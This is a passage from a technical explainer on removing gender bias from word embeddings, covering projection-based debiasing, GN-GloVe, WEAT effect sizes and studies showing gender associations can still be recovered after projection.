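The top two pairs are among the ten that define g, so they should fit it well. For the other four, more than half of the squared distance between the words lies in directions other than g. Projecting g out of both *king* and *queen* would leave about 65% of the squared distance between them. Some of the remaining distance may reflect gender that g fails to capture, and some may have nothing to do with gender.

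After equalising, the two words in each pair differ only in the sign of their gender coordinate. *Monastery*, whose gender coordinate was near zero before, becomes about as male as *king*. Flipping the sign of the gender coordinate of *king* now gives exactly the vector of *queen*, so the edited embedding would pass the recombinable test for every equalised pair. The procedure has made the naive picture of *grandmother* as "wise" plus "gal" true.

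Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a softer variant for applications that need some of these distinctions. It looks for a single matrix T, and multiplies every word vector by it, gendered words included. The best T makes this sum as small as possible:

(change in the dot products between all words) + λ × (dot products of neutral words with g, after the change)

Both parts are sums of squares. The first keeps the embedding close to the original, the second pushes the gender of neutral words towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. A very large λ removes the gender component of neutral words completely, as neutralising does. Bolukbasi and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and found the result less effective at removing stereotypes. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) describes another way to remove gender partially, in which the user can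 choose how much to remove from each group of words.

### The 2016 results

The results of neutralising and equalising looked very good:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pairs among the top 150 she–he analogies | 19% | 6% |
| Word similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Analogy puzzles (MSR) | 57.0 | 57.0 |

The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to ..." also changed, from *nurse* to *physician*.

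The first row concerns completeness. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their search for word pairs whose difference is nearly parallel to she − he after projecting out the gender direction, and crowd workers rated nine pairs as stereotypes, down from 29.

Most of that drop was unavoidable, because 24 of the 29 original stereotypes consist of two words that the procedure neutralises, and such pairs always score zero. Equalising *she* and *he* makes their difference an exact multiple of g. Neutralised words have a coordinate of zero along g, so the difference between any two of them is perpendicular to g. The pair *sewing* and *carpentry* therefore cannot appear on the new list, however stereotyped the rest of their vectors may be.

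The other five include a word from the list of 218 with definitional gender, such as *housewife* or *diva*. So do all nine stereotypes on the new list, which include hostess–bartender and ballerina–dancer. Among pairs that could still score, the number of stereotypes therefore rose from five to nine. Pairs with a gendered word now fill the whole list, and many, such as *deer* and *elk*, are just odd, so the rise isn't a sign that the embedding got worse. But the fall from 19% to 6% is very weak evidence of how much gender the neutral words still carry.

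The change from *nurse* to *physician* has a similar explanation. After the procedure, *doctor* + *she* − *he* equals *doctor* plus some multiple of g. Every neutral word is perpendicular to g, so the neutral words rank only by their similarity to *doctor*. The program excludes *doctor* itself and returns a near-synonym. Swapping *he* and *she* would not change the order of the neutral words.

The original answer also depended on the settings of the pair-scoring method. When Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary size and how far apart the two words could be, the method completed "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist*, *nurse midwife* or *woman*.

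The remaining three rows help show whether projecting out gender damaged other meanings. If it had, these scores should have dropped, but they stayed nearly the same. RG and WS are lists of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the score measures how well the cosines agree with the ratings. The MSR analogy puzzles are mostly about grammar. The scores also barely changed in the full embedding of three million words, where RG went from 76.1 to 76.5, WS went from 70.0 to 69.7, and MSR stayed at 71.2.

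It is unsurprising that the benchmark scores did not drop, since removing any one direction out of 300 changes very little. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the coordinates of 327 occupations along g had an average absolute value of 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for a random direction in 300 dimensions. When two words each have a coordinate of 0.08, the gender direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their dot product, so removing it hardly changes their similarity. Some pairs, such as *receptionist* and *softball*, lose much more, but a benchmark of general vocabulary averages over many pairs.

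### Collecting gender in one coordinate

Projection edits an embedding after training. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) instead changed the training to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate of each vector. One could then drop that coordinate and keep the others. They called the result GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe).

Ordinary GloVe training adjusts the vectors to reduce one quantity, the error in predicting how often words occur near each other. GN-GloVe reduces a sum of three:

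J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the usual GloVe error. J_D gets smaller as male and female seed words move apart in the last coordinate. One version pulls male words towards 1 there and female words towards −1. J_E is the sum of the squared dot products of the neutral words with a gender direction v, so training pushes neutral words towards being perpendicular to v. The program computes v at the start of each pass through the data by averaging the differences between male words and their female partners in all coordinates except the last.

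Dropping the last coordinate should make *uncle* and *aunt* more alike but not identical, because the two words can still differ in gender in their other coordinates. J_E does not remove those differences, since it covers only neutral words, and the method relies on them to find v.

The last coordinate widely separates *waiter* from *waitress*, but it also separates *doctor* from *housekeeper*, so it holds stereotypical as well as definitional gender. To see how much gender was left, Zhao and colleagues measured the average size of occupations' projections on he − she. It was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and 0.052 in GN-GloVe, which is 35% lower. The 2016 procedure reduced it to 0.019.

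GN-GloVe did better at telling the two kinds of gender apart. Zhao and colleagues built 440 puzzles, each with four pairs of words: one that differs in definitional gender, such as waiter–waitress, one stereotype, such as doctor–nurse, and two unrelated pairs, such as dog–cat and cup–lid. The task was to pick the pair most like he–she. These are the percentages of puzzles in which each embedding picked the definitional pair:

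| | All 440 puzzles | 40 puzzles with pairs not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 57.5% |
| GloVe after the 2016 procedure | 84.1% | 25% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 75% |

The 97.7% mostly measures how well the training met its objective, since 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were among its seed words. The second column is a fairer test of whether the last coordinate holds something general. GN-GloVe still scores highest there, but the 40 puzzles use only two definitional pairs, so one awkward pair could change the result a lot. The 25% for the 2016 procedure is what random guessing would give. Perhaps the procedure neutralised some of these words by mistake, a risk that Zhao and colleagues point out for any method that needs a list of neutral words in advance.

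General embedding quality changed little, as in 2016. GN-GloVe matched human similarity ratings slightly better than GloVe on most of six benchmarks, but it scored 68.9% on the main analogy benchmark, compared with 70.8% for GloVe.

One of their experiments measured gender without a projection. They trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." With GloVe vectors, the program scored 30.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5 points, and leaving out GN-GloVe's last coordinate reduced it to 16.1, so the program was using gender information in that coordinate. More than half of the original gap remained without it, though some of that may come from the program's training text rather than from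 the vectors.

### Why zero proves so little

The most direct measure of success is the average size of the neutral words' coordinates along g. In Responsibly's code for the Google News vectors, projection reduces this average from 0.073 to about 0.000000002. Projecting out a direction always makes the coordinates along it zero, apart from rounding error, whatever the direction means, so this result can't show that the embedding has lost its gender information or that g captured it.

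Subtracting a component perpendicular to the gender direction g can't change a word's coordinate along g. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) took the principal components of gendered word pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings, and removed them one by one and in growing groups. Removing the first component brought the average projection of neutral words on g close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing later ones made hardly any difference. Kresin and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that direct gender bias is concentrated in one direction, but both results follow from the algebra if g is the first component, or close to it.

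The result of their other measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), was not guaranteed by its definition. WEAT compares two groups of words, for example about careers and about family, by how much closer each is to male words than to female words. In all three embeddings, the WEAT score fell more slowly and less regularly as Kresin and colleagues removed components, and sometimes rose. No single component had much effect on it. They conclude that these associations are spread over many dimensions. The invented example above shows one way this can happen. *Babysit* had a gender coordinate of exactly zero but was still much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, because those two words also differed in another direction.

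They also found that removing more components changed more of the words' nearest neighbours. The 2016 benchmark scores therefore don't indicate how much a larger removal would degrade the embeddings.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, call the 2016 procedure "a perfect solution" for removing the gender direction from neutral words. They object that the direction is a way of measuring a word's gender, and a word can keep its gender even when this measure no longer detects it. They trained a classifier on vectors after each method had supposedly removed gender, and it could still tell formerly female-leaning words from formerly male-leaning ones with 89% accuracy after the 2016 procedure and 97% in GN-GloVe.

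## How much gender can be recovered after the projection?

The figures of 89% and 97% come from one of several recovery tests that Gonen and Goldberg ran in 2019. They labeled words as male-leaning or female-leaning by each word's coordinate along he − she in the original embedding, then tried to tell the two groups apart using the edited vectors.

They left out words with definitional gender, such as *mother* and *queen*, using the lists that came with each method. They also dropped rare words and anything with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,189 words for the Google News vectors and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. In the news vocabulary, the most female-leaning words were *petite*, *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sassy*, and the most male-leaning were *rookie*, *burly*, *hero*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. The lists evidently omitted *mums*, which can also mean chrysanthemums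 in American newspapers.

### Clusters, neighbours and a classifier

For the clustering test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words and used k-means to sort their edited vectors into two groups. K-means starts with two arbitrary centres and assigns each word to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its words and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It uses no labels, so it can only find a division that is already prominent in the vectors.

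In the Google News vectors, the two groups matched the former leanings of 92.5% of the 1,000 words after the 2016 procedure, compared with 99.9% before it. With GN-GloVe, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Random grouping would give about 50%.

The clusters provide another way to measure a word's lean. After the projection, *nurse* is no closer to female words such as *she* than to their male partners, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which also used to lean female. Gonen and Goldberg therefore measured a word's bias by neighbours, which is how many of its nearest neighbours originally leaned male or female.

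In the original vectors, neutral words that lean male tend to sit near each other, as do those that lean female. For each of 48,088 common words, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson took the 100 nearest neutral neighbours and subtracted the share that leaned male from the share that leaned female. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with about 0.1 if the two kinds of word were scattered at random.

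Most of this pattern survives the projection. The correlation between bias by neighbours and a word's original coordinate along he − she fell from 0.741 to 0.686 when Gonen and Goldberg counted neighbours in the edited news vectors instead of the original ones. For professions alone, the correlation fell further, from 0.747 to 0.606, so the share of the variation that the neighbours account for (the square of the correlation) dropped from 56% to 37%.

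Gonen and Goldberg took the 2,500 most male-leaning and the 2,500 most female-leaning words, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. After the 2016 procedure, it classified 88.88% correctly, making about 445 mistakes, compared with 70 on the original vectors. This classifier is non-linear (it uses an RBF kernel) and classifies a new word mainly by the training words closest to it. It therefore relies on much the same information as the neighbour count, so the two results are not really independent.

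| | Google News vectors | After the 2016 procedure | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, 4,000 test words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of lean with bias by neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The classifier's near-perfect scores on the unedited embeddings are unsurprising and best read as an upper bound, since the labels come from those same vectors. A classifier only has to recover the he − she direction, and a linear one can do so without error, as *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) found for GloVe vectors with labels of the same kind.

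The GN-GloVe column is ambiguous because Gonen and Goldberg don't state whether they dropped the last coordinate, where the method collects gender. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) clustered gender-leaning words with and without that coordinate. With it, k-means separated the words almost perfectly at every sample size. Without it, accuracy fell to 88.5% on the largest sample but stayed at 99.7% or above on the two smaller ones. Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6% therefore looks more like a result without the coordinate. If so, the gender lean is present in the other 299 coordinates.

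### Associations with first names

The remaining experiments use WEAT, the word association test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words to the left or right of a screen as fast as they can. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, give the example of someone who sorts faster when "thin people" and "good" share a key than when "fat people" and "good" do. WEAT measures the similarity of word vectors instead of reaction times, so it needs no human subjects, as *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) points out.

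Take eight female names (Amy, Joan, Lisa and so on), eight male names (John, Paul, Mike and so on), eight family words and eight career words. Each name w gets a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with the family words − average cosine of w with the career words

The test statistic is the sum of the female names' scores minus the sum of the male names' scores. To see whether the result could be a coincidence, the program splits the sixteen names into two groups of eight in other ways and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real split. There are 12,870 ways to split sixteen names into two labelled groups of eight, so a p-value of 0.00016 corresponds to two splits.

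Gonen and Goldberg ran three such tests on the edited vectors. Two of them normally use words such as *girl* and *brother*, but the 2016 procedure equalises many of those words, so Gonen and Goldberg used first names in all three:

| p-value | After the 2016 procedure | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Family and career | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Arts and mathematics | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Arts and science | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

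All six p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, though 0.0467 is barely below it, with about 600 splits giving an association at least as strong. A p-value doesn't measure the strength of an association, and Gonen and Goldberg give no values for the original embeddings, so we can't tell from these results how much the editing weakened it.

Wang and colleagues report effect sizes for the same three comparisons before and after the 2016 procedure. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, and it can't exceed 2.

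| Effect size | word2vec before | After | GloVe before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and career | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Arts and mathematics | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Arts and science | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

In both embeddings, female names remain strongly associated with family and male names with careers. The other two associations nearly vanish in GloVe, although the one with mathematics was not significant to begin with. In GN-GloVe, by contrast, the effect size for arts and mathematics was 1.21, more than double that of ordinary GloVe, and dropping the gender coordinate raised it to 1.43.

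WEAT has weaknesses too. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that when each group contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2. This is because the effect size divides the difference between the two scores, s₁ − s₂, by their standard deviation, which is half the absolute difference. By this measure, *door* is more male than *curtain* when compared with *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when compared with *man* and *woman*. Lists of eight words reduce the problem, but the result still depends on which words someone picks.

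Cosine also divides by vector length, which grows with a word's frequency. A word whose dot products with *male* and *female* are equal can therefore still score as biased if one of those two words is more common in the text. Both flaws affect the scores before and after the projection, so they make the absolute values more doubtful than the changes.

### Recovering a place on an axis

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it, because most pairs of words are about as similar after the projection as before.

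The clustering, neighbour and classifier tests recover a word's former position on the he − she axis. For neutral words, that position reflects association with male or female contexts. The tests exclude words like *aunt* by design, so their results have no bearing on whether "female" can be separated from *aunt*. The tests also mainly cover words near the ends of the axis. The clustering test uses 1,000 words, or 4% of the news vocabulary, and the classifier test uses 5,000, or 19%. Words near the middle would presumably be harder to sort.

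A less obvious problem is that the labels come from he − she, whereas the 2016 procedure removes g, the first principal component of ten pair differences. In the Google News vectors, 89% of the squared distance between *she* and *he* lies along g, which gives the two directions a cosine of 0.94. If h is the unit vector along he − she, with g pointing the same way, then

h = 0.94 g + 0.33 u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to g. Projecting out g leaves a word's coordinate along u untouched, and that coordinate contributed to the score that gave the word its label.

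If the words' coordinates along g and u were independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, the sign of the u coordinate alone would give the correct label for about 73% of the 5,000 words in the classifier test and about 80% of the more extreme 1,000. The true contribution is probably smaller, because words tend to vary more along the gender direction than along most others. The mismatch may therefore have contributed to the classifier's 88.88% accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain it.

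Other gender pairs fit g less well than *she* and *he*. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson found an average cosine of 0.5 between the differences of the ten pairs. Kresin and colleagues (2026) used a list of more than ten pairs. In the embeddings they studied, the first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the pair differences, so removing only that component leaves about half of the variance. The first five components together accounted for just under 80%.

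Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend removing the span of the pair differences, meaning every direction that one can build by adding and subtracting them. They prove that, for an embedding that reproduces its word counts perfectly, this is equivalent to training on a text where every other word has the same association with both members of each pair. (The proof also requires leaving the vectors at their original lengths, which the 2016 procedure doesn't do.)

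Even then, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Removing man − woman can leave gender information in *policeman* and *policewoman* if their difference points in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after the projection, but they didn't test it.

Two replications are relevant to the mismatch, and their results differ somewhat. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) repeated the clustering and classifier tests on word2vec embeddings they trained on newspaper text and on Wikipedia. They took their labels from a separate gender direction, based on 23 word pairs from the family section of a standard analogy test. The labels therefore don't depend on *he* and *she* alone, but they still come from a different axis than the one removed.

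The clustering score is 1 when the groups match the labels perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated. The projection left the clusters largely intact. Even a stronger version, which removed two directions and also equalised thousands of paired first names, lowered the score by only 11% on the newspaper text and 1% on Wikipedia. Swapping male and female names and words in about half of the training documents lowered it by 58% and 39% respectively. After the swapping, a classifier could still label 88.9% of the words correctly on Wikipedia, and it did significantly better than that after every other treatment, including the projection.

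Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested words that are gendered by definition, using analogies that should still hold after the projection, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. On Wikipedia, the best version of the projection raised the error rate from 8.7% to 18.8%. The projection had damaged gender information in these words as well as failing to remove it from neutral ones.

Wang and colleagues recovered much less gender. They labelled words by their cosine with the gender direction from the ten pairs, the same direction they then removed. K-means grouped the projected word2vec vectors with 74% to 80% accuracy, depending on how many words they used, and the projected GloVe vectors with only 59% to 68%. Before the projection, accuracy was always above 99%.

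One would expect a drop like this if part of Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5% came from the mismatch between the two directions. But Wang and colleagues also skipped rescaling every vector to length 1, so settling the question would require an experiment that changed only the labels. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) likewise attributes the surviving clusters to a mismatch between the direction people remove and the one along which the bias lies. It instead removes the first principal component of the leaning words themselves.

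However, a low clustering score is weaker evidence that gender has been removed than a low classifier score. K-means finds only the most prominent division among the words, so a score of 59% could mean either that gender is gone or that another difference is now more prominent. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, non-linear classifiers could still predict gender from GloVe vectors after 30 directions were removed.

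### Gender or sport?

K-means may be grouping Gonen and Goldberg's words partly by topic. Of the ten male-leaning examples they list, at least five are typical of sports coverage: *rookie*, *training camp*, *journeyman*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*. The female-leaning ones include *bra*, *burqa*, *sew*, *diets* and *breastfeeding*. Separating sport from clothing, without any information about gender, would therefore divide the words fairly well, though ten examples from each end are a small sample.

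*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) and a later version of the same work, *The SAME score* (2022), object that the recovered groups may reflect "other relations independent of the bias attributes", such as different types of occupation that happen to go with gender stereotypes. On this view, the surviving clusters are not evidence that a word's coordinate along the gender direction is a bad measure of its gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who include Gonen, similarly concede that an association between *engineer* and *car* may have little to do with gender.

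Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson's tests on animal names suggest that a word's neighbours reflect its topic more than its gender. Bias by neighbours agreed with the animals' actual sex little better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.42 for coordinates along a gender pair. This makes sense if *hen* and *rooster* have largely the same neighbours, most of them about farms. Bias by neighbours was also less stable than the coordinates when the researchers switched between gender pairs. Fewer than 15% of professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs.

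The professions are the hardest of Gonen and Goldberg's results to explain by topic, because all the words are jobs and separating sport from clothing would not help a program much. Their correlation also fell the most in the news vectors, as we would expect if broad topics had kept the figure for the whole vocabulary high. But jobs also differ in topic. *Nurse* and *caregiver* are both about looking after people, and their vectors would probably be similar even in a text that never mentioned anyone's sex.

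The projection fails the completeness test because words' gender associations can still be recovered afterward, either from remaining gender information or from the words' topics. If they are recovered from gender information, the gender component is larger than one direction. If they are recovered from topic, the projection may have removed the whole component. The 2019 tests can't distinguish between these cases. A better test would compare words on the same topic that have different gender associations.

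Later work has mostly reused the tests unchanged. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (2021) repeats the clustering, neighbour and classifier tests on GloVe vectors, again with labels from he − she. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) clusters stereotyped professions and finds that most methods do no better than the original embeddings, which it takes as support for Gonen and Goldberg. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) cites their finding as established without retesting it. In 2026, Kresin and colleagues ran new experiments on fixed word vectors, but used WEAT rather than clustering or a classifier. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 recovery tests.

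### The missing control

All of these results would be easier to interpret if someone had run the same test on a direction that has nothing to do with gender. For example, one could score the vocabulary along pizza − Tuesday, take the 500 words at each end, project the direction out and see whether k-means can still separate the two groups. It probably could, because one end would be full of food words and the other of words for days and schedules, and food words resemble one another along many directions besides the one removed.

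Gonen and Goldberg report no control of this kind, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that removes an arbitrary direction from word embeddings and then tries to recover each word's position along it. Without one, we cannot tell whether 88.88% is high or low for a single direction.

The closest experiments used newer language models and addressed a different question. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed random directions from the internal vectors of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then measured how well the models still performed. In a companion experiment that kept only a few random directions, the results varied so much that three directions could match the full model or do far worse. A single random direction is therefore a poor basis for comparison, and a control for gender would need many.

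*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) tested, as a control, a direction learned from shuffled labels. Removing it hardly affected a program's ability to predict the real labels, whereas removing the direction learned from the real labels made the predictions collapse. This control shows that what is lost depends on which direction is removed, but not whether a word's place along the shuffled direction could still be recovered after its removal.

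The result would also depend on the kind of arbitrary direction used. Pizza − Tuesday has a topic at each end, as he − she apparently does, while a direction made of random numbers would have no obvious topic. If the word vectors formed a perfectly round cloud, with no relation between coordinates, a recovery test on a random direction would score 50%. Real embeddings do not have this shape, so the score would be higher, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

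If the figure for pizza − Tuesday were also near 89%, gender would be no harder to remove than any other contrast between words, and the 2019 results would reflect a general property of embeddings. If it were much lower, gender would be unusually widespread in the vectors.

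## Why does gender survive in the neighbourhoods?

The *pizza* and *Tuesday* control would probably also give a fairly high score, because typical words keep most of their neighbours after one direction is removed. But Gonen and Goldberg tested the most strongly gendered words, and the result for those words needs a further explanation.

### What the projection does to similarity

Take two word vectors w and v of length 1, so that their cosine is simply w·v. Each is the sum of a part along the gender direction g and a residual vector perpendicular to g. In the dot product, the mixed terms are zero, which leaves

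w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥

So the dot product of the residual vectors is w·v − (w·g)(v·g). The residual vectors are also shorter than 1. By Pythagoras, the length of w⊥ is √(1 − (w·g)²), and the same goes for v⊥. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine after the projection:

cos(w⊥, v⊥) = [w·v − (w·g)(v·g)] / [√(1 − (w·g)²) · √(1 − (v·g)²)]

For two words with an original similarity of 0.60, the formula gives these results:

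| Gender coordinates | Similarity after the projection |
|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.560 |
| 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.597 |
| 0.30 and −0.30 | 0.758 |
| 0.08 and −0.08 | 0.610 |

The average size of an occupation word's gender coordinate is 0.08. If two words have coordinates of that size and lean the same way, removing the gender direction lowers their similarity by less than half of one per cent. Even with coordinates of 0.30, about that of *sister*, the similarity only falls to 0.56.

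Removing the gender direction makes words that lean opposite ways more similar, which can change the ranking of a word's nearest neighbours. Suppose a female-leaning word has one neighbour that leans female and another, slightly less similar, that leans male. If all three words have gender coordinates of 0.08 in size, the male-leaning neighbour overtakes the other only if its original similarity was less than 0.013 lower. If the coordinates are 0.30, that limit rises to 0.18.

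An ordinary word should therefore keep nearly all its neighbours, while a strongly gendered one could swap many of its neighbours for others. Yet most of the strongly gendered words in the 2019 clustering test still ended up in the right group. The two groups must have differed in other directions too, or removing the gender direction would have mixed them.

### Softball and the receptionist

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this problem in 2016. They used the term indirect bias for associations between neutral words that arise from gender, and measured it by the share of the original similarity that the projection removes:

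β(w, v) = [w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)] / w·v

For the first pair in the table above, β is 7%, and for the second it is 0.4%.

Their example is *softball* and *football*. They ranked occupations along the difference between these two words and looked at the extremes. These are the five occupations closest to the softball end:

| Before the projection | β with *softball* | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
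| pitcher | −1% | pitcher |
| bookkeeper | 20% | infielder |
| receptionist | 67% | major leaguer |
| registered nurse | 29% | bookkeeper |
| waitress | 35% | investigator |

At the football end, β was 2% for *footballer*, 31% for *businessman* and 42% for *maestro*. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that *receptionist* is close to *softball* largely because of gender, whereas *pitcher* is close to it because of what pitchers do.

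The 67% is a share of a similarity that was probably small. If both words had a gender coordinate of 0.30, β would reach 67% only if their original cosine was about 0.13. Close neighbours have much higher cosines, so the same gender coordinates make up a much smaller share of their similarity.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, calculated β between each of about 275,000 neutral words and its 100 nearest neighbours, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. On a weighted average, 11.5% of the neighbours had a β above 3%, 3.8% above 5%, and 1.5% above 7%. The projection therefore removes at most 5% of the similarity between a word and more than 95% of its neighbours. This average includes words like *sky* and *keyboard*, so strongly gendered words may well lose more.

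They also looked at each word's neighbours after the 2016 procedure, still calculating β from the original vectors. The share with a β above 5% fell from 3.8% to 1.5%, so the procedure separates many of the pairs whose similarity depended most on g. The groups that Gonen and Goldberg recovered probably come more from the many neighbours whose similarity depended very little on g.

β cannot measure the gender that remains in those neighbours. Once two words have gender coordinates of zero, their β is zero, however much other gender information they share. *Bookkeeper* is still fourth on the softball list after the projection, and β gives no indication of whether that has anything to do with gender. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) similarly objects that β relies on too limited a definition of a word's original gender association.

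Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent measure of how much of a similarity is due to gender, and they offered the new softball list only as an example of "promising qualitative improvements". They considered *infielder* and *major leaguer* free of gender bias, even though nearly everyone whom newspapers call a major leaguer is a man. Gonen and Goldberg complain that the 2016 paper mentions indirect bias mostly as a nuance and doesn't measure how widespread it is before and after the projection.

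### A tilted cloud

After the gender direction is removed, a word's original gender coordinate can still be inferred from other directions in which male-leaning and female-leaning words differ. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, gender and care work. If words about care tend to lean female, the two coordinates are correlated. Projecting out gender sets every word's gender coordinate to zero but leaves its care coordinate unchanged, and the care coordinate still gives a clue to what the gender coordinate was.

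If the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.5 and followed bell curves centred on zero, the care coordinate would have the same sign as the old gender coordinate for two words in three. If they were uncorrelated, the signs would match for only half the words.

The same holds in 300 dimensions. The covariance matrix Σ is a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together across the words. Multiplying it by g gives a vector, Σg, whose entries are the covariances between each coordinate and the gender coordinate. The projection deletes only the part of Σg that lies along g. For the residual vectors to have no correlation with the old gender coordinate, nothing else may be left, so Σg must be a multiple of g:

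Σg = λg

A vector that meets this condition is an eigenvector of Σ. In two dimensions, it points along the long or the short axis of the cloud. *LEACE* (2023) proves the corresponding result for class labels. After a linear edit, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the edited vectors have zero covariance with the labels. For two labels, such as male-leaning and female-leaning, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average vector. A curved boundary might still separate them.

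The gender direction g comes from principal component analysis of the ten pair differences, so it is an eigenvector of the matrix that describes how those differences vary. The residual vectors of *nurse*, *rookie* and thousands of other neutral words depend on a different matrix, which describes how the neutral words vary. There is no particular reason for g to be an eigenvector of both, so some correlation almost certainly remains.

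Removing an eigenvector of the neutral words' own covariance matrix leaves residual vectors that have no correlation with the coordinate along that eigenvector. But they may still be correlated with the coordinate along he − she, which the recovery tests use for their labels. *MDR Cluster-Debias* comes close to this approach by removing the first principal component of the leaning words.

### How weak cues add up

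The remaining correlations could each be small and together still reveal a word's lean. Suppose the residual vectors have 100 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 and an average of 0.2 among female-leaning words and −0.2 among male-leaning ones. The two groups overlap almost completely on any single coordinate, and guessing a word's lean from the sign of that coordinate is right only 58% of the time.

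The sum of all 100 coordinates averages 20 for female-leaning words and −20 for male-leaning ones. The variances add up to 100, so the sum has a standard deviation of 10. Each average is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the sum correctly classifies about 98% of the words. Deleting any one coordinate lowers this accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

In this example, gender would be hard to see in the similarity of any two words. The cosine would average about 0.04 for words that lean the same way and about −0.04 for words that lean opposite ways, but individual cosines would typically vary by 0.1. The difference would become clear only when someone compared a word with the average of several hundred others or trained a classifier on them. So a projection could leave plenty of gender information even when β is tiny for nearly every pair of words.

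The 98% accuracy depends heavily on assuming that the coordinates are independent. If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, accuracy would drop to about 73%, because the random variation would cancel out less. Real embeddings lie somewhere between these invented cases. Kresin and colleagues found that removing any single component had little effect on word associations, which is consistent with many weak cues but doesn't show how many there are.

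A single projection can sometimes remove information that is spread over many coordinates. The 100 small shifts together form one direction, from the average male-leaning word to the average female-leaning word, and anyone who knew that direction could project it out in one step. The difference between *she* and *he* may point in a different direction.

### Gender, or what goes with it?

These cues may come from topics associated with one gender, like the sports words in the recovery tests. They may also come from gender itself. If *receptionist* and *hairdresser* both occur near *she*, *Mrs* and *husband*, those contexts could have shifted both vectors in several directions, of which g is only one.

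In the GloVe vectors of Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, the neighbours of *schoolteacher* include *homemaker* in second place, *housewife* in fourth and *waitress* in eighth. The neighbours of *receptionist* include *housekeeper* in ninth place and *hairdresser* in fifteenth. Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues call these proximities "illicit", meaning that they largely come from gender. Gender is a plausible explanation for *schoolteacher* and *waitress*, but schoolteachers and homemakers both spend a lot of time with children, and receptionists and hairdressers both deal with customers.

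A classifier can't settle the question, because it may use a topic even when it doesn't need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. In one of their illustrations, each example has two coordinates, gender and profession. If the female examples nearest the boundary are at (1, 0.5) and the nearest male ones are at (−1, −0.5), a boundary that depends only on gender separates them perfectly with a margin of 1. A tilted boundary that also depends on profession has a margin of 1.12, so training selects that one.

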